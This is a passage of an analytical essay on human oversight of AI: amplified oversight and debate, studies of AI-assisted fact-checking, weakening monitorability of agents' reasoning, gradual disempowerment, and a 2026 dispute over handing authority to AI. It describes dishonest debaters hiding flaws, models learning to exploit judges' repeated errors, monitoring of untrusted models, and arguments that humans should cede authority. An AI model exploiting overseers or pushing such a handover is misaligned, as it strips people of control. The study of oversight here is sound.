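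However, the result depends heavily on the yearly chance of AGI. If that chance is 20 per cent, which means even odds of AGI in about three years, bringing enhancement forward by a decade improves humanity's chances by only about a hundredth of a percentage point. The calculation also assumes that enhancement is certain to save the world once it arrives.

Benson-Tilsen thinks methods for enhancing adults would probably take decades to develop as well, so they may not avoid the wait. Geneticists can learn which variants go with intelligence by studying people who are already alive, but nobody has similar data on the effects of altering an adult brain with surgery or drugs. To get a single data point, a researcher would have to treat a volunteer, wait perhaps a year while they learned to use their new abilities, and test them in a way that practice couldn't distort. Animal tests can help to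 show that a treatment is safe, but not that it makes people better at philosophy. Benson-Tilsen says he would probably join a project to enhance adults if it had resources on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

Yudkowsky and Soares draw the stricter conclusion from the timetable that governments would first have to stop companies from developing more advanced AI. Making people smarter than Einstein, they write, is "not a plan for how not to die in 2028 or 2032." They argue that even people well past Einstein's level probably couldn't solve alignment and build a safe superintelligence in the middle of a race, and that the plan needs many enhanced researchers with years or decades to work. Yudkowsky and Soares invite people who dislike enhancement to support the halt anyway and argue about the rest later.

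Benson-Tilsen also wants a halt, but he asks what people would do with it, since a pause only delays the danger if nobody makes progress on a lasting solution. If enhancement is that solution, getting it a year sooner helps as much as making the pause last a year longer. Optimistic estimates have the first enhanced researchers starting work in 25 to 35 years, so the pause would have to last at least that long.

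## When AI helps the people who supervise AI

Developers can improve the supervision of AI by giving the people they already employ an AI assistant, without waiting for a more capable generation of people. This is called amplified oversight. It fits both of the first two meanings of amplification, because the assistant helps a person make a judgement, and that judgement is then used to train a model.

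Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, give the example of an AI that writes legal contracts several thousand pages long. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to check one. With amplified oversight, training could go like this:

1. The model writes a contract.
2. A second model looks for flaws. It might report that page 40 lets the tenant leave after five years, while page 2,310 charges rent for ten. In another version, two models argue about whether the contract is sound.
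3. A lawyer reads the two passages and decides whether they conflict with what the client wanted.
4. The lawyer's verdict becomes a reward or a penalty, and training makes the model more likely to write contracts that lawyers approve.

Steps 2 and 3 are decision support. A client who only wanted to know whether to sign could stop after step 3. Step 4 is training, which adds ability to the model.

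Mistakes also do more harm during training. A lawyer who overlooks a flaw while advising a client lets one bad contract through. If lawyers keep overlooking the same kind of flaw during training, the model isn't penalized for it and may learn to produce more such flaws if they make a contract look better.

### Google DeepMind's definition

Researchers at Google DeepMind, where Shah and colleagues work, introduced the term "amplified oversight" because the older "scalable oversight" can also mean checking very many outputs. Their standard is that a person's feedback on an AI's output should be as good as it would be if the person understood all the system's reasons for producing it and could reflect on the decision without limit.

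For example, someone judging a move by AlphaGo might call it a blunder because they can't see what it will achieve forty moves later. To meet the standard, an assistant would have to make the move's purpose clear to them. This may not always be possible. Shah and colleagues note that a model may act on statistical patterns that nobody can put into a short explanation.

The company's safety approach starts with amplified oversight, which supplies the feedback for training the model. Developers then look for unusual situations in which the model needs more feedback. If training still fails, a second line of defence treats the model like an untrusted employee, monitoring what it does and limiting what it can access.

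The second line is necessary partly because good feedback can still produce a misaligned model. Suppose every client in the contract training happened to be a landlord. Even if all the lawyers' verdicts were correct, the model might learn to favour landlords instead of clients. Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. They aim amplified oversight only at the other source of misalignment, feedback that rewards the wrong thing.

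They say that these methods generally keep people involved in training, evaluation and monitoring, so that human values prevail. But people may delegate some judgements to an AI, or let it imitate them, as their trust in it grows. They say it is an open question how people should take part.

### Why two models might argue

If a lawyer cannot tell whether the assistant's criticism is correct, another model can criticise that criticism. This leads to debate, in which two copies of an AI argue for opposite answers and a person picks the winner. Google DeepMind planned to concentrate on this method.

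Debate is attractive because the judge doesn't have to examine every claim. Suppose a debater's conclusion rests on a tree of claims as large as the tree of questions in iterated amplification, with six levels and a million claims at the bottom. At each level, the opponent picks the claim that looks weakest and the two argue only about that one, so the judge follows six steps. The debater has a reason to get all million claims right because the opponent could pick any of them.

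This works only if keeping up a lie is harder than exposing one. A known problem is the obfuscated argument, in which a dishonest debater supports a false conclusion with, say, a hundred difficult steps. One step is wrong, but neither debater knows which. The honest debater can only guess, with a 1 per cent chance of picking the flawed step, so the judge usually sees no refutation.

*A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes a partial solution called prover-estimator debate. The honest debater gives a probability that each step is correct, instead of having to find the bad one. If it rates all hundred steps as 99 per cent likely, and they are independent, the chance that the whole argument holds is only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. To defend the argument, the dishonest debater must say which probability is unreasonable, and it can't, because it has hidden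 the flaw from itself too.

According to Shah and Farquhar, most of the Google DeepMind team's work on amplified oversight now consists of experiments with debate. The team had not published these experiments by July 2026, so outsiders can't tell whether debate is working for them. The team has also tried to make the overseer's job easier by training a model one step at a time, using the overseer's judgment of whether each step will help in the long run. A model trained this way gains nothing from a trick that takes several steps to work, even if the overseer would never have noticed the trick.

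The wider safety group has moved towards aligning the company's current Gemini models and monitoring AI agents as they work. It used to avoid such projects because they took a lot of effort and seemed unlike the problems of superhuman AI. It now thinks near-future models may drive AI research, which would make it very important that they are aligned.

### What the experiments found

Earlier experiments gave mixed results, as Shah and colleagues recount. AI-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries in a 2022 study and bugs in code in a 2024 study, but in the code study, people working with the AI critic did no better than the critic alone. In two other 2022 studies, debate did not make judges significantly more accurate. In a later study it did when the debaters were skilled humans, but not when they were GPT-4. Debate helped mainly when the debaters had read a text that the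 judge had not. In another 2024 study, where the debaters had no such advantage, debate did not do significantly better than simply asking the judge, a weaker AI model, for an answer.

Recent results with human judges are better. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) asked people with differing prior beliefs to judge factual claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 per cent. The comparison method was consultancy, in which one AI argues for one answer, and it lowered accuracy by 1.3 per cent. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the share of correct judgements rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after people followed a debate. Those who began with little confidence improved the most.

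The second study also reports that the benefit carried over to related topics, where accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent. But the p-value for that increase is 1.0, so it is no evidence of a real effect. Judges who are right 57.6 per cent of the time would still reward the wrong answer more than four times in ten. Training can tolerate a good deal of random error, but it works much less well when judges keep making the same error, because the model can learn to exploit it.

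AI judges might be cheaper, but the two studies give mixed evidence for using them. On the COVID-19 claims, AI judges given the profile and beliefs of a particular person reached 78.5 per cent accuracy with debate, compared with 70.1 per cent for people. In the 2026 study, weaker AI models gained nothing comparable from debate in most settings, and in some they became less accurate. These results are compatible because the first is about how accurate the judges were, and the second is about how much debate improved their accuracy.

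All of this concerns questions with correct answers. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) used subjective questions instead, and found that AI debaters persuaded judges more when arguing for positions the debaters already held. This is encouraging if a model's positions are sound, but much less so if training has left it with bad values, since it would then argue most persuasively for those.

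### Fact-checking with an assistant

The most detailed study of how to help human judges is *Human-AI Complementarity*, by Rishub Jain, Sophie Bridgers and other researchers at Google DeepMind. Raters judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, then called Bard, were factually accurate. Trained fact-checkers had already established the correct answers. The raters were paid participants recruited through the website Prolific and had no special skill in checking facts.

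The researchers also trained an AI to do the job. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded the badly formatted attempts and took the most common verdict. They used the share of remaining attempts that gave this verdict as the AI's confidence, so 20 "accurate" verdicts from 33 usable attempts meant a confidence of 61 per cent.

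The AI was right about 87.7 per cent of the sentences, compared with 75.1 per cent for individual people and 80.6 per cent for the majority verdict of several people. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62 per cent or less, it was right about only 60.5 per cent, while the majority verdict was right about 71.3 per cent.

The researchers therefore let the AI decide the other 1,638 sentences and gave people these 280. People got about 30 more of them right than the AI had, which raised accuracy on the whole set from 87.7 to 89.3 per cent. People and the AI together did better than either alone because the researchers had found the sentences on which people were still more accurate. Most human-AI pairs do not achieve this. However, the researchers chose the 62 per cent cut-off using the same data on which they measured the gain, so the gain might be a little smaller on new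 sentences.

### The help that did not mislead

The researchers next tested whether the AI could help people judge these 280 sentences, even though it was worse at judging them than people were. They compared ten groups of about 72 people each. One group had no help. Eight groups saw different parts of the AI's work, from search results alone to everything, including its verdict and confidence score. The last group saw a debate, with one write-up arguing that the sentence was accurate and another arguing that it wasn't.

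Only one kind of help made people significantly more accurate: search results with selected quotations, and no reasoning or verdict. The table shows why.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Accuracy on all 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | About 45% (implied by the other figures) | 69.8% |

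People who saw the reasoning and the verdict did best when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they did far worse than people with no help, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. The screen showed warnings in several places that the AI could be mistaken. In another test, the researchers doubled the hourly pay of anyone who reached 80 per cent accuracy, and people still relied on the AI too much.

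Quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Someone checking whether strawberries are a good source of vitamin C can read that 100 grams contain 58.8 milligrams and that an adult needs 40 a day, and draw their own conclusion. The quotations may be accurate even if the AI misreads them.

Debate neither helped nor misled people. Their accuracy with it was 64.9 per cent, slightly lower than with no help, though the difference could be due to chance. They may have ignored the debate because it was twice as long as any other kind of help. The researchers had also not trained the model to argue both sides, so this was not a strong test of debate.

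They then collected more ratings from people who saw the quotations. The majority verdict was right on 84.5 per cent of the 280 sentences, and accuracy on the whole set reached 91.3 per cent. Some of this gain may have come from practice, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again. The researchers later tested a more practised group, in which individuals with no help were right 82.7 per cent of the time on the full set. In this group, the quotations made no significant difference, and showing the full output with its verdict and confidence made people less accurate.

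The sentences date from late 2023 and early 2024, and the researchers built the assistant from Gemini 1.5 Pro. With a current model, people would probably have the advantage on fewer sentences. The study also covers only half of amplified oversight, because nobody trained a model on the 91.3 per cent verdicts and checked whether it became more truthful. Even this half depended on knowing the right answers. In a 2024 talk, *Scalable Oversight*, Bridgers described a "sandwich" in which the assistant is better than the raters but worse than expert fact-checkers, so the experts can measure whether its help works. Once AI outperforms the experts, researchers will need another way to measure this.

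### From Ought to Elicit

Ought, a research non-profit, moved from one meaning of amplification to the other. The Alignment Forum's *Ought* describes it as working on "factored cognition," or breaking thinking into smaller parts.

Ought tested this with people and no machine learning. In one experiment, it divided up the evaluation of arguments about film reviews so that each participant saw only a small part, with very little context. The participants stood in for the copies of a model in iterated amplification, which relies on small pieces of work like these.

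A reader of Owain Evans's post about the experiments later asked what had become of them, and what that implied for alignment methods that use decomposition. Their ending doesn't imply much. Nobody expected a small group of people to solve very hard problems in tiny pieces, and the method might still work with far more pieces, or with software doing some of the splitting. Ought had looked for a success that could support an argument for safety, so a disappointing result would not have shown that the idea was hopeless. But the work didn't produce a success on a hard problem either.

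Ought turned to forecasting tools and then to Elicit, an AI research assistant. A scientist reviewing fifty papers might ask Elicit whether each one was a double-blind study. James Brady, Elicit's head of engineering, confirmed that users do ask this. A typical answer gives a level of confidence and points to the most relevant phrases in the paper. Brady wanted Elicit to go on to suggest research directions and find critiques, and he thought factored cognition could extend to journalism, think-tanks and policy work.

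Ought kept the technique when it changed direction. Elicit breaks a large question, such as whether a treatment works, into small ones that a model can answer from the text. Ought also still wanted reasoning that people can read and that really produces the conclusion. But a scientist now draws the conclusion from the small answers, whereas iterated amplification would have used them to train a model to reach it by itself.

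### Predicting what the user would do

Developers usually train a large language model (LLM) to act as a helpful assistant with its own personality. The post *LLMs as amplifiers, not assistants* instead proposes a model that predicts what the user would produce with more time, energy or resources. Asked for an essay on the American Civil War, it would predict the essay that this user would have written after several hours of research.

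The post takes someone who wants a piece of fiction they will really like, and gives them more and more resources:

- With a few hours alone, they would write an amateur short story. The model works like a long autocomplete, and the user can keep the result or throw it away. This is decision support.
- With a year, they might write a novel. The post suggests iterated amplification as a way to approximate this.
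- With $1,000, they could take a writing class and hire an editor. With $1 million, they could hire a team to make a film to their taste.
- With an assistant who does all the work for free, they would write only the request. This is the ordinary chatbot, described as a prediction.

The argument for safety is that such a model predicts what its user would actually do, and users wouldn't plot against themselves. This is convincing for the short story, since the user could spend an afternoon writing one and compare it with the prediction. But as the post acknowledges, a model that predicts only what the user could do in an afternoon is no more capable than the user.

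Each further step makes the model more capable but its predictions harder to check. Nobody will spend a year on one story to see whether the model was right, and according to the post, it is unclear what spending a year on a single email to a manager would even involve. The film crew have their own aims, so a model that predicts them accurately must also predict how some of them might deceive their employer. A prediction of what the assistant would write has no right answer, because no such person exists. Rewarding the model for good results weakens this check further, because the model is then hardly predicting anything. By the time the model can do things the user can't, it is no longer safe in the way autocomplete is.

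The post itself is an example of the safe end. Its writer gave Claude Opus 4 earlier writing and a rough outline, and Claude predicted the finished text. The writer combined several predictions, edited them heavily and wrote some parts from scratch. One commenter wondered whether the method had really removed Claude's assistant personality or the assistant was only playing along.

### Could an AI predict the judges?

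If a model can predict what a user would write, it might also predict what a human judge would decide. This possibility came up in the comments on a post by Bridgers, Jain and colleagues about their work on fact-checking.

The researchers expect people to remain necessary even if AI becomes the better rater overall. One reason is that people and AI have different weaknesses, so a model would find it harder to fool both. Another is that AI raters might one day sabotage the process. Their most disputed reason is that people are, by definition, more accurate than any AI on questions about what people want.

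A commenter named Charlie replied that people give different answers in different contexts, sometimes reject their own answer when they think about how they reached it, and might even prefer an AI's method to their own. He also argued that a committee reviewing an AI's proposal is a physical system, so an AI that is good at predicting such systems could predict the committee's verdict and use that as feedback. If the prediction were accurate, the committee wouldn't have to meet, which he thought might be safer because somebody could manipulate a real committee.

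Bridgers, answering for the group, dropped the word "accurate." She agreed that people can be wrong about what follows from their values, but said they are still the source of information about those values. If nobody would endorse an action even under the best conditions, she argued, it isn't in line with human values. She suggested that selected people could deliberate on a series of questions, and an AI would draft rules for itself from their deliberations. The people would criticise the draft, and the AI could point out where their criticisms contradicted each other. She also asked how anyone would know that the AI's predictions were right without asking people. She accepted that people could do less if a check showed the predictions were right, but they would have to keep checking, because values change and a model might behave differently once it is in use.

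Much of the disagreement is therefore about how often to ask people directly instead of relying on an AI's prediction of their answer. Suppose an AI has correctly predicted a citizens' panel's decisions on 190 of 200 transit plans. That record is a good reason to trust its prediction for another plan of the same kind, but a weak reason to trust it on a kind of transport no panel has considered. Finding out what a panel would decide in that case requires convening one.

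But Charlie's point about inconsistency makes the prediction harder to use. Suppose a panel that reads one briefing would approve a plan and a panel that reads another would reject it. Even if the AI predicted both verdicts perfectly, somebody would still have to decide which briefing was fair. Charlie's answer was to look for a notion of human values that holds up despite such disagreements, but he did not claim that anyone had found one.

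### Supervision is getting harder

Developers also monitor AI agents at work, partly because of Bridgers's worry about how a model behaves once it is in use. A common method is to have one model review another's actions and the reasoning the second model writes before acting. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in May 2026, drew on 25 interviews with experts to describe how such oversight could deteriorate.

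By December, the institute had evidence from its own pre-release tests of frontier models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let a monitor catch an AI agent doing something undesirable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

The finding about monitoring also matters for training. Under Google DeepMind's standard, a judge should understand all the reasons behind an output, and a model's written reasoning is one of the few places where an assistant can look for them. Shah and Farquhar consider written reasoning very useful on difficult tasks, which a model often can't complete without it. They are also preparing for models whose reasoning nobody can read. For those models, they expect to rely next on measures that limit the harm a misaligned model can do.

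## Who is in control under each meaning

If nobody can read a model's reasoning, its developers may still be able to switch it off. They would then have one part of human control without another. Supporters of all three kinds of amplification hope to keep humans in control, so it helps to break that phrase into four questions:

1. Who has the added ability once the process is done?
2. Who makes the decision?
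3. Can a person check the reasons for it?
4. Can people stop or reverse it?

Even in ordinary life, the person who controls a job may not be able to do it or judge the result. Someone who hires an electrician decides whether to rewire the kitchen and can cancel the job halfway through. But the electrician has the skill, and most customers can't tell good wiring from bad.

### Licensing a drug

Suppose a medicines regulator has to decide whether to license a new blood thinner. According to the 100,000-page application, the drug prevents 40 strokes and causes 15 serious bleeds for every 10,000 patients who take it for a year. Somebody has to check whether those figures are right, and then judge whether preventing 40 strokes is worth causing 15 serious bleeds.

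The regulator could use a model trained by iterated amplification, in which experienced officials split up old applications and weighed the answers. It could keep its officials and give them AI tools. Or it could employ cognitively enhanced officials, though they would not be available for decades.

| | Model trained by iterated amplification | Officials with AI tools | Enhanced officials |
|---|---|---|---|
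| Who has the added ability? | The model | The officials and their tools together | The officials |
| Who makes the decision? | The method leaves this open | The officials, at least formally | The officials |
| Can a person check the reasons? | Only partly, because the model may not reason as its trainers did | Yes, if the tools show the evidence and there is time to read it | Yes, but perhaps only another enhanced person |
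| Can people stop or reverse it? | Yes, if the law allows it and somebody can still do the work | Yes, as long as the officials can manage without the tools | Yes, but ministers and judges may not know when they should |

Iterated amplification puts a lot of human judgement into the model. In the regulator's case, the model would learn how officials weigh strokes against bleeds, mostly from H′, the model that stands in for them. Christiano and colleagues also expect the model to eventually help with the weighing, so the officials' role could shrink even before training ends.

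After training, the model can assess applications whether or not those officials still work there. The regulator might treat its assessment as one opinion among several, or let it issue licences unsupervised. Iterated amplification is compatible with both because it is a method for training a model and doesn't specify who makes decisions afterwards.

The model's reasons are hard to check. Training leaves a readable record of smaller questions, such as one about bleeds in patients over 75 and another about patients who dropped out of the trial, but the finished model doesn't have to reason in those steps. An official could ask the finished model those questions again. If it called the bleeds trivial in one reply and recommended a strong warning about them in the next, the official would know something was wrong. Consistent replies would show only that sensible reasoning could lead to the verdict,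 not that the model reasoned that way.

The regulator can withdraw any licence, however it was issued, and can turn the model off. But if the regulator has dismissed its assessors because the model made them unnecessary, turning the model off would stop all new licences until replacements were trained. Patients would be waiting for treatment, so ministers would come under strong pressure to turn the model back on.

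Officials who use AI tools lose the added ability if the supplier withdraws the tools. They then have only their own skill, which may have declined, as the doctors' skill seems to have done after colonoscopy clinics introduced AI. The officials sign the licence, so the decision is formally theirs, but how well they can check it depends on the tool. If the tool points to page 61,204, where three patients who bled disappear from the results, an official can look for herself. A fluent recommendation gives her less to check, and people in the fact-checking study followed such verdicts even when they were wrong.

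The officials may end up approving what they don't understand. An official who gets one application a month can work through the evidence, but one who gets ten a day, each with a recommendation that is nearly always right, will probably start signing them without checking the evidence. By Ashby's measure, a yes or no supplies one bit of selection, and the tool determines the rest. The agency can't detect this problem from its records, because an official who agrees with the tool 199 times out of 200 may have an excellent tool or may have stopped reading. The regulator could test for it by occasionally including an application with a known error, such as one that omits the bleeds at one hospital, and counting how many officials notice.

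Reversing a decision is easier here than with a model that works alone, because officials who still assess drugs every day could continue without the tools, though more slowly. This advantage is lost once the officials only sign off on the tools' assessments.

Enhanced officials do best on the first two questions, because the ability is their own and they don't have to trust a machine's verdict. They would also keep the ability if they left for a better-paid job at a drug company.

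The third question is less straightforward. Twelve enhanced officials might approve the drug because of a statistical argument that takes them an afternoon to understand and would take the best ordinary statistician two years. Humans have checked the reasons and are in control, but we should ask which humans, because the health minister, the judge who hears an appeal and the patients all have to trust the twelve. Their position is not so different from relying on a model.

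Most people can't check a licensing decision today either. They rely on experts, whom a court can question and a minister can dismiss, and who may have to take the drug themselves one day. The same would be true of enhanced officials. But today thousands of scientists outside the regulator can examine its reasoning and embarrass it if they find a mistake. That outside check would be much weaker if only a few dozen people could follow the argument and most of them worked for the regulator or the drug companies. It would recover if enhancement became common, as Benson-Tilsen hopes it will.

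### Where the mind ends

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers gave the best-known argument against drawing a line between people and their tools. Their paper *The Extended Mind* (1998) describes Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to remember in a notebook he always carries. When he hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address in his notebook, sees that it is on 53rd Street, and goes. Inga has a good memory, so she recalls the address. We would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers think we should say the same about Otto, because his notebook does for him what her memory does for her. They argue that a process that would count as thinking if it happened in the head should also count when it happens outside it.

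On this view, an official with a good AI tool is a more able thinker, and decision support differs from cognitive enhancement only in where the parts are. Engelbart thought of a writer with pencil and paper in much the same way. It seems arbitrary to count a chip on a desk as a tool but the same chip under the skull as part of a person. One could even call a whole regulator, with its staff, files and models, a single thinking system.

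This is a good challenge to the first question. If the official and the tool form one mind, that mind has the added ability, and we don't need to divide the ability between them.

It doesn't help much with the second. Suppose the tool recommends the blood thinner and the official signs without reading anything. If the tool is part of her mind, "the official decided" is true. But nobody looked at the bleeding figures, and a patient who suffered a serious bleed would still want to know that.

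The theory is misleading on the third question. Clark and Chalmers count Otto's notebook as part of his mind because he always has it, can easily consult it, and automatically accepts what he finds in it. By these criteria, the less an official questions her tool, the stronger the case for counting it as part of her mind. But the same unquestioning habit led radiologists to accept wrong suggestions from what they thought was an AI.

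There are reasons to demand inspection of a tool, though a defender could call this unfair because nobody inspects their own nerve cells before trusting a memory. Otto wrote his notebook himself, and Clark and Chalmers mention that he had consciously accepted each entry when he wrote it down, though they weren't sure that this was necessary. An official has never accepted the tool's conclusions before she reads them, and the company that supplies it can change it overnight. The tool may also serve every official in the building. If it misreads a certain kind of trial, all the officials who trust it make the same mistake, whereas only one person gets lost if Inga misremembers an address.

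Whether people can reverse a licence depends on the law and on what the staff can do without the tool. Neither depends on where philosophers draw the boundary of the mind, so the extended mind thesis affects only the first of the four questions and not the three that matter to the patient.

### Reviewing work that keeps getting longer

People can check reasons and stop a mistake only if they have time. The evaluation organisation METR measures AI by its time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the horizon on METR's tasks, which are largely software, is doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours. A model still fails half the tasks at its time horizon, so somebody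 has to check which ones it failed.

A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase each year, since 2^(12/3.6) is about 10. Suppose this trend continues, and reviewing a piece of work takes a tenth of the time a person would need to do the work.

| | Now | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of task, in human time | 27 hours | 270 hours | 2,700 hours |
| Time for a full review | 2.7 hours | 27 hours | 270 hours |
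| Share a person can review in 2.7 hours | All of it | 10 per cent | 1 per cent |

In two years, a full review of one task would take a person nearly seven weeks. Reviewers could read a random sample instead, which can reveal errors that an AI repeats but will usually miss a single decisive one. Someone who reads 1 per cent of a 2,700-hour analysis has a 1 per cent chance of seeing a fatal error that occurs once, but about a 63 per cent chance of seeing an error that occurs in a hundred scattered places. Reviewers could also ask another AI to find the passages worth reading, as in amplified oversight, but they would then depend on that AI not to miss anything.

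The trend may not continue, and it may not apply to a regulator's work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also tested models on tasks that need more judgement. The models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding how many bleeds are worth accepting to prevent a stroke is more like those tasks than like coding. People therefore have a good reason to keep making such decisions, although they still have no more time to read the analysis behind each one.

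The technology writer Ramez Naam doubts the trend itself. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares estimates based on METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimated task length is 33 times the figure from OpenAI's data and 41 times the figure from Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so real work would be only a year and a half behind if it were improving at METR's pace. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predict. If he is right, reviewers have considerably longer to prepare.

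Statistical checks of METR's results have been more favourable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about four months of progress at the current pace, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Since public models are now well past half an hour, this casts more doubt on the early part of the trend than on the recent part.

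A regulator also has some choice about speed. It already makes companies wait for a licence, and it could refuse to license drugs faster than its staff can understand the evidence. Someone defending a hospital's computers against an AI attacker doesn't have that option. But patients may also die while the regulator reviews a good drug.

### Losing control without a handover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control to AI gradually as well as suddenly, even if no AI seeks power. According to the paper, economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, go on strike and choose what to buy, and partly because economies and governments need people's work. About 60 per cent of American national income goes to labour, and consumer spending, which depends largely on people's earnings, makes up about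 70 per cent of the economy. A government that depends on its citizens' work and taxes has a reason to look after them. If most of its revenue came from taxes on AI companies, that reason would be weaker.

Competition makes the change hard to resist. AI can decide faster than people, so Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on strict human oversight to lose to firms that don't. The successful firms can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which weakens the institutions that might have protected human oversight. In the milder outcome, people are rich but have little say in what the economy produces. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet their basic needs. Making each AI do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent this.

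A medicines regulator could lose control in the same way. Suppose it takes a year to assess a drug, while a neighbouring country uses AI and takes a week. Companies apply to the neighbour first, and patients ask why they have to wait. The regulator lets AI check the statistics, then write the summaries, then handle renewals. Each step is reasonable and would be easy to undo. Ten years later, officials still sign every licence and nobody has formally handed the decision to the AI, but none of them can check its reasons or assess an application without it. Hiring enhanced officials would help only as long as they could keep up.

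The philosopher Petr Jedlička objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that such scenarios leave out society's response. He says Kulveit and colleagues count only the feedback that makes things worse, and describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He prefers the historian Alex Roland's picture, in which a technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it.

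The history of drug licensing supports Jedlička. Around 1960 the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, and many governments responded by making their licensing rules much stricter. If a drug approved by AI caused a disaster, governments might likewise pass laws requiring human assessors.

Kulveit and colleagues did consider whether people would notice and organise, and answer that people might not, because economic pressure also affects the governments and media they would have to act through. Thalidomide was also an easy case in that everyone could see the harm. A slow loss of influence during an economic boom might never produce a scandal. Jedlička is right that the outcome isn't inevitable, but his objection gives no reason to expect resistance to come in time or succeed.

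### The dispute of November 2026

Some people in the AI industry apparently think an AI takeover is inevitable. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this belief the "silent consensus." According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he told an audience at Harvard that the consensus reflects what people expect to happen, not what they think would be good. He later adapted the lecture into an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), on how people could keep control of their institutions. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an employee of a large AI company who didn't want humanity to end up ruled by an AI but could see no other option, and who still thought it much better than everyone dying.

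Such a belief could help make itself true. Jedlička gives the example of a bank that fails because its customers all withdraw their money, thinking it is about to fail. Similarly, the people best placed to prevent a handover may not try to if they consider it certain.

The argument became public on 25 November. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, a report for the news site Axios, Mills (2026) wrote that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. They reason that once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than anyone, refusing to hand over authority would be irrational or even unethical. They compare this to self-driving cars, which they say people should use if the cars are statistically safer. Mills also cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had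 said in February that people would want AI to take over decisions on which lives or safety depend, though society would need time to adapt. He had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei has often argued for human control and that the company trains its AI model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

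Executives at other companies had already spoken against a handover. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He distinguished between AI governing society, which he opposes, and AI completing a task from start to finish, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and drew a comparison with autocracy, which he said would be wrong even if it were more efficient. He thinks letting AI complete tasks is clearly desirable in many cases, but that companies may need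 to slow or stop some uses, including AI that builds the next generation of AI without enough supervision. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that his reply did not address his earlier remarks.

Amodei's distinction between tasks and governing is useful in the regulator's case, because an AI could design a cancer drug while people kept the power to license it. But licensing also consists of tasks, such as checking the statistics, comparing the drug with existing treatments and drafting the decision. If AI completes all of them, people still formally govern, but they approve decisions they don't understand. The distinction settles who should make the decision but doesn't ensure that anyone can check the reasons. Castro also quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose biggest fear is that within five, ten or twenty years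 people "will just have no idea what is happening anymore," which could happen even if no AI ever held office.

The comparison with self-driving cars has a similar gap. Nearly everyone agrees that fewer crashes are better, so crash statistics can show that an AI should drive. Statistics could also show that an AI predicts strokes and bleeds better than any official, but not how many bleeds are worth accepting to prevent a stroke. The comparison therefore supports letting the AI make the predictions but not the whole decision.

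*Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that his rivals repeat slogans like "human control and agency" without doing anything different in their products. This complaint is also fair up to a point, since OpenAI and Meta, like Anthropic, are building AI that does more and more work without a person. But it applies to Anthropic as well unless the company can say how people will check that work.

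Governments have begun to use the same language. On 30 November the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). He wants to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Disclosure and independent checks would make it easier to examine an AI's work. But a regulator whose officials sign whatever the AI recommends could still claim that humans were in control, unless the compact also required it to keep enough people who can assess a drug themselves.

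## Whether human aims survive the process

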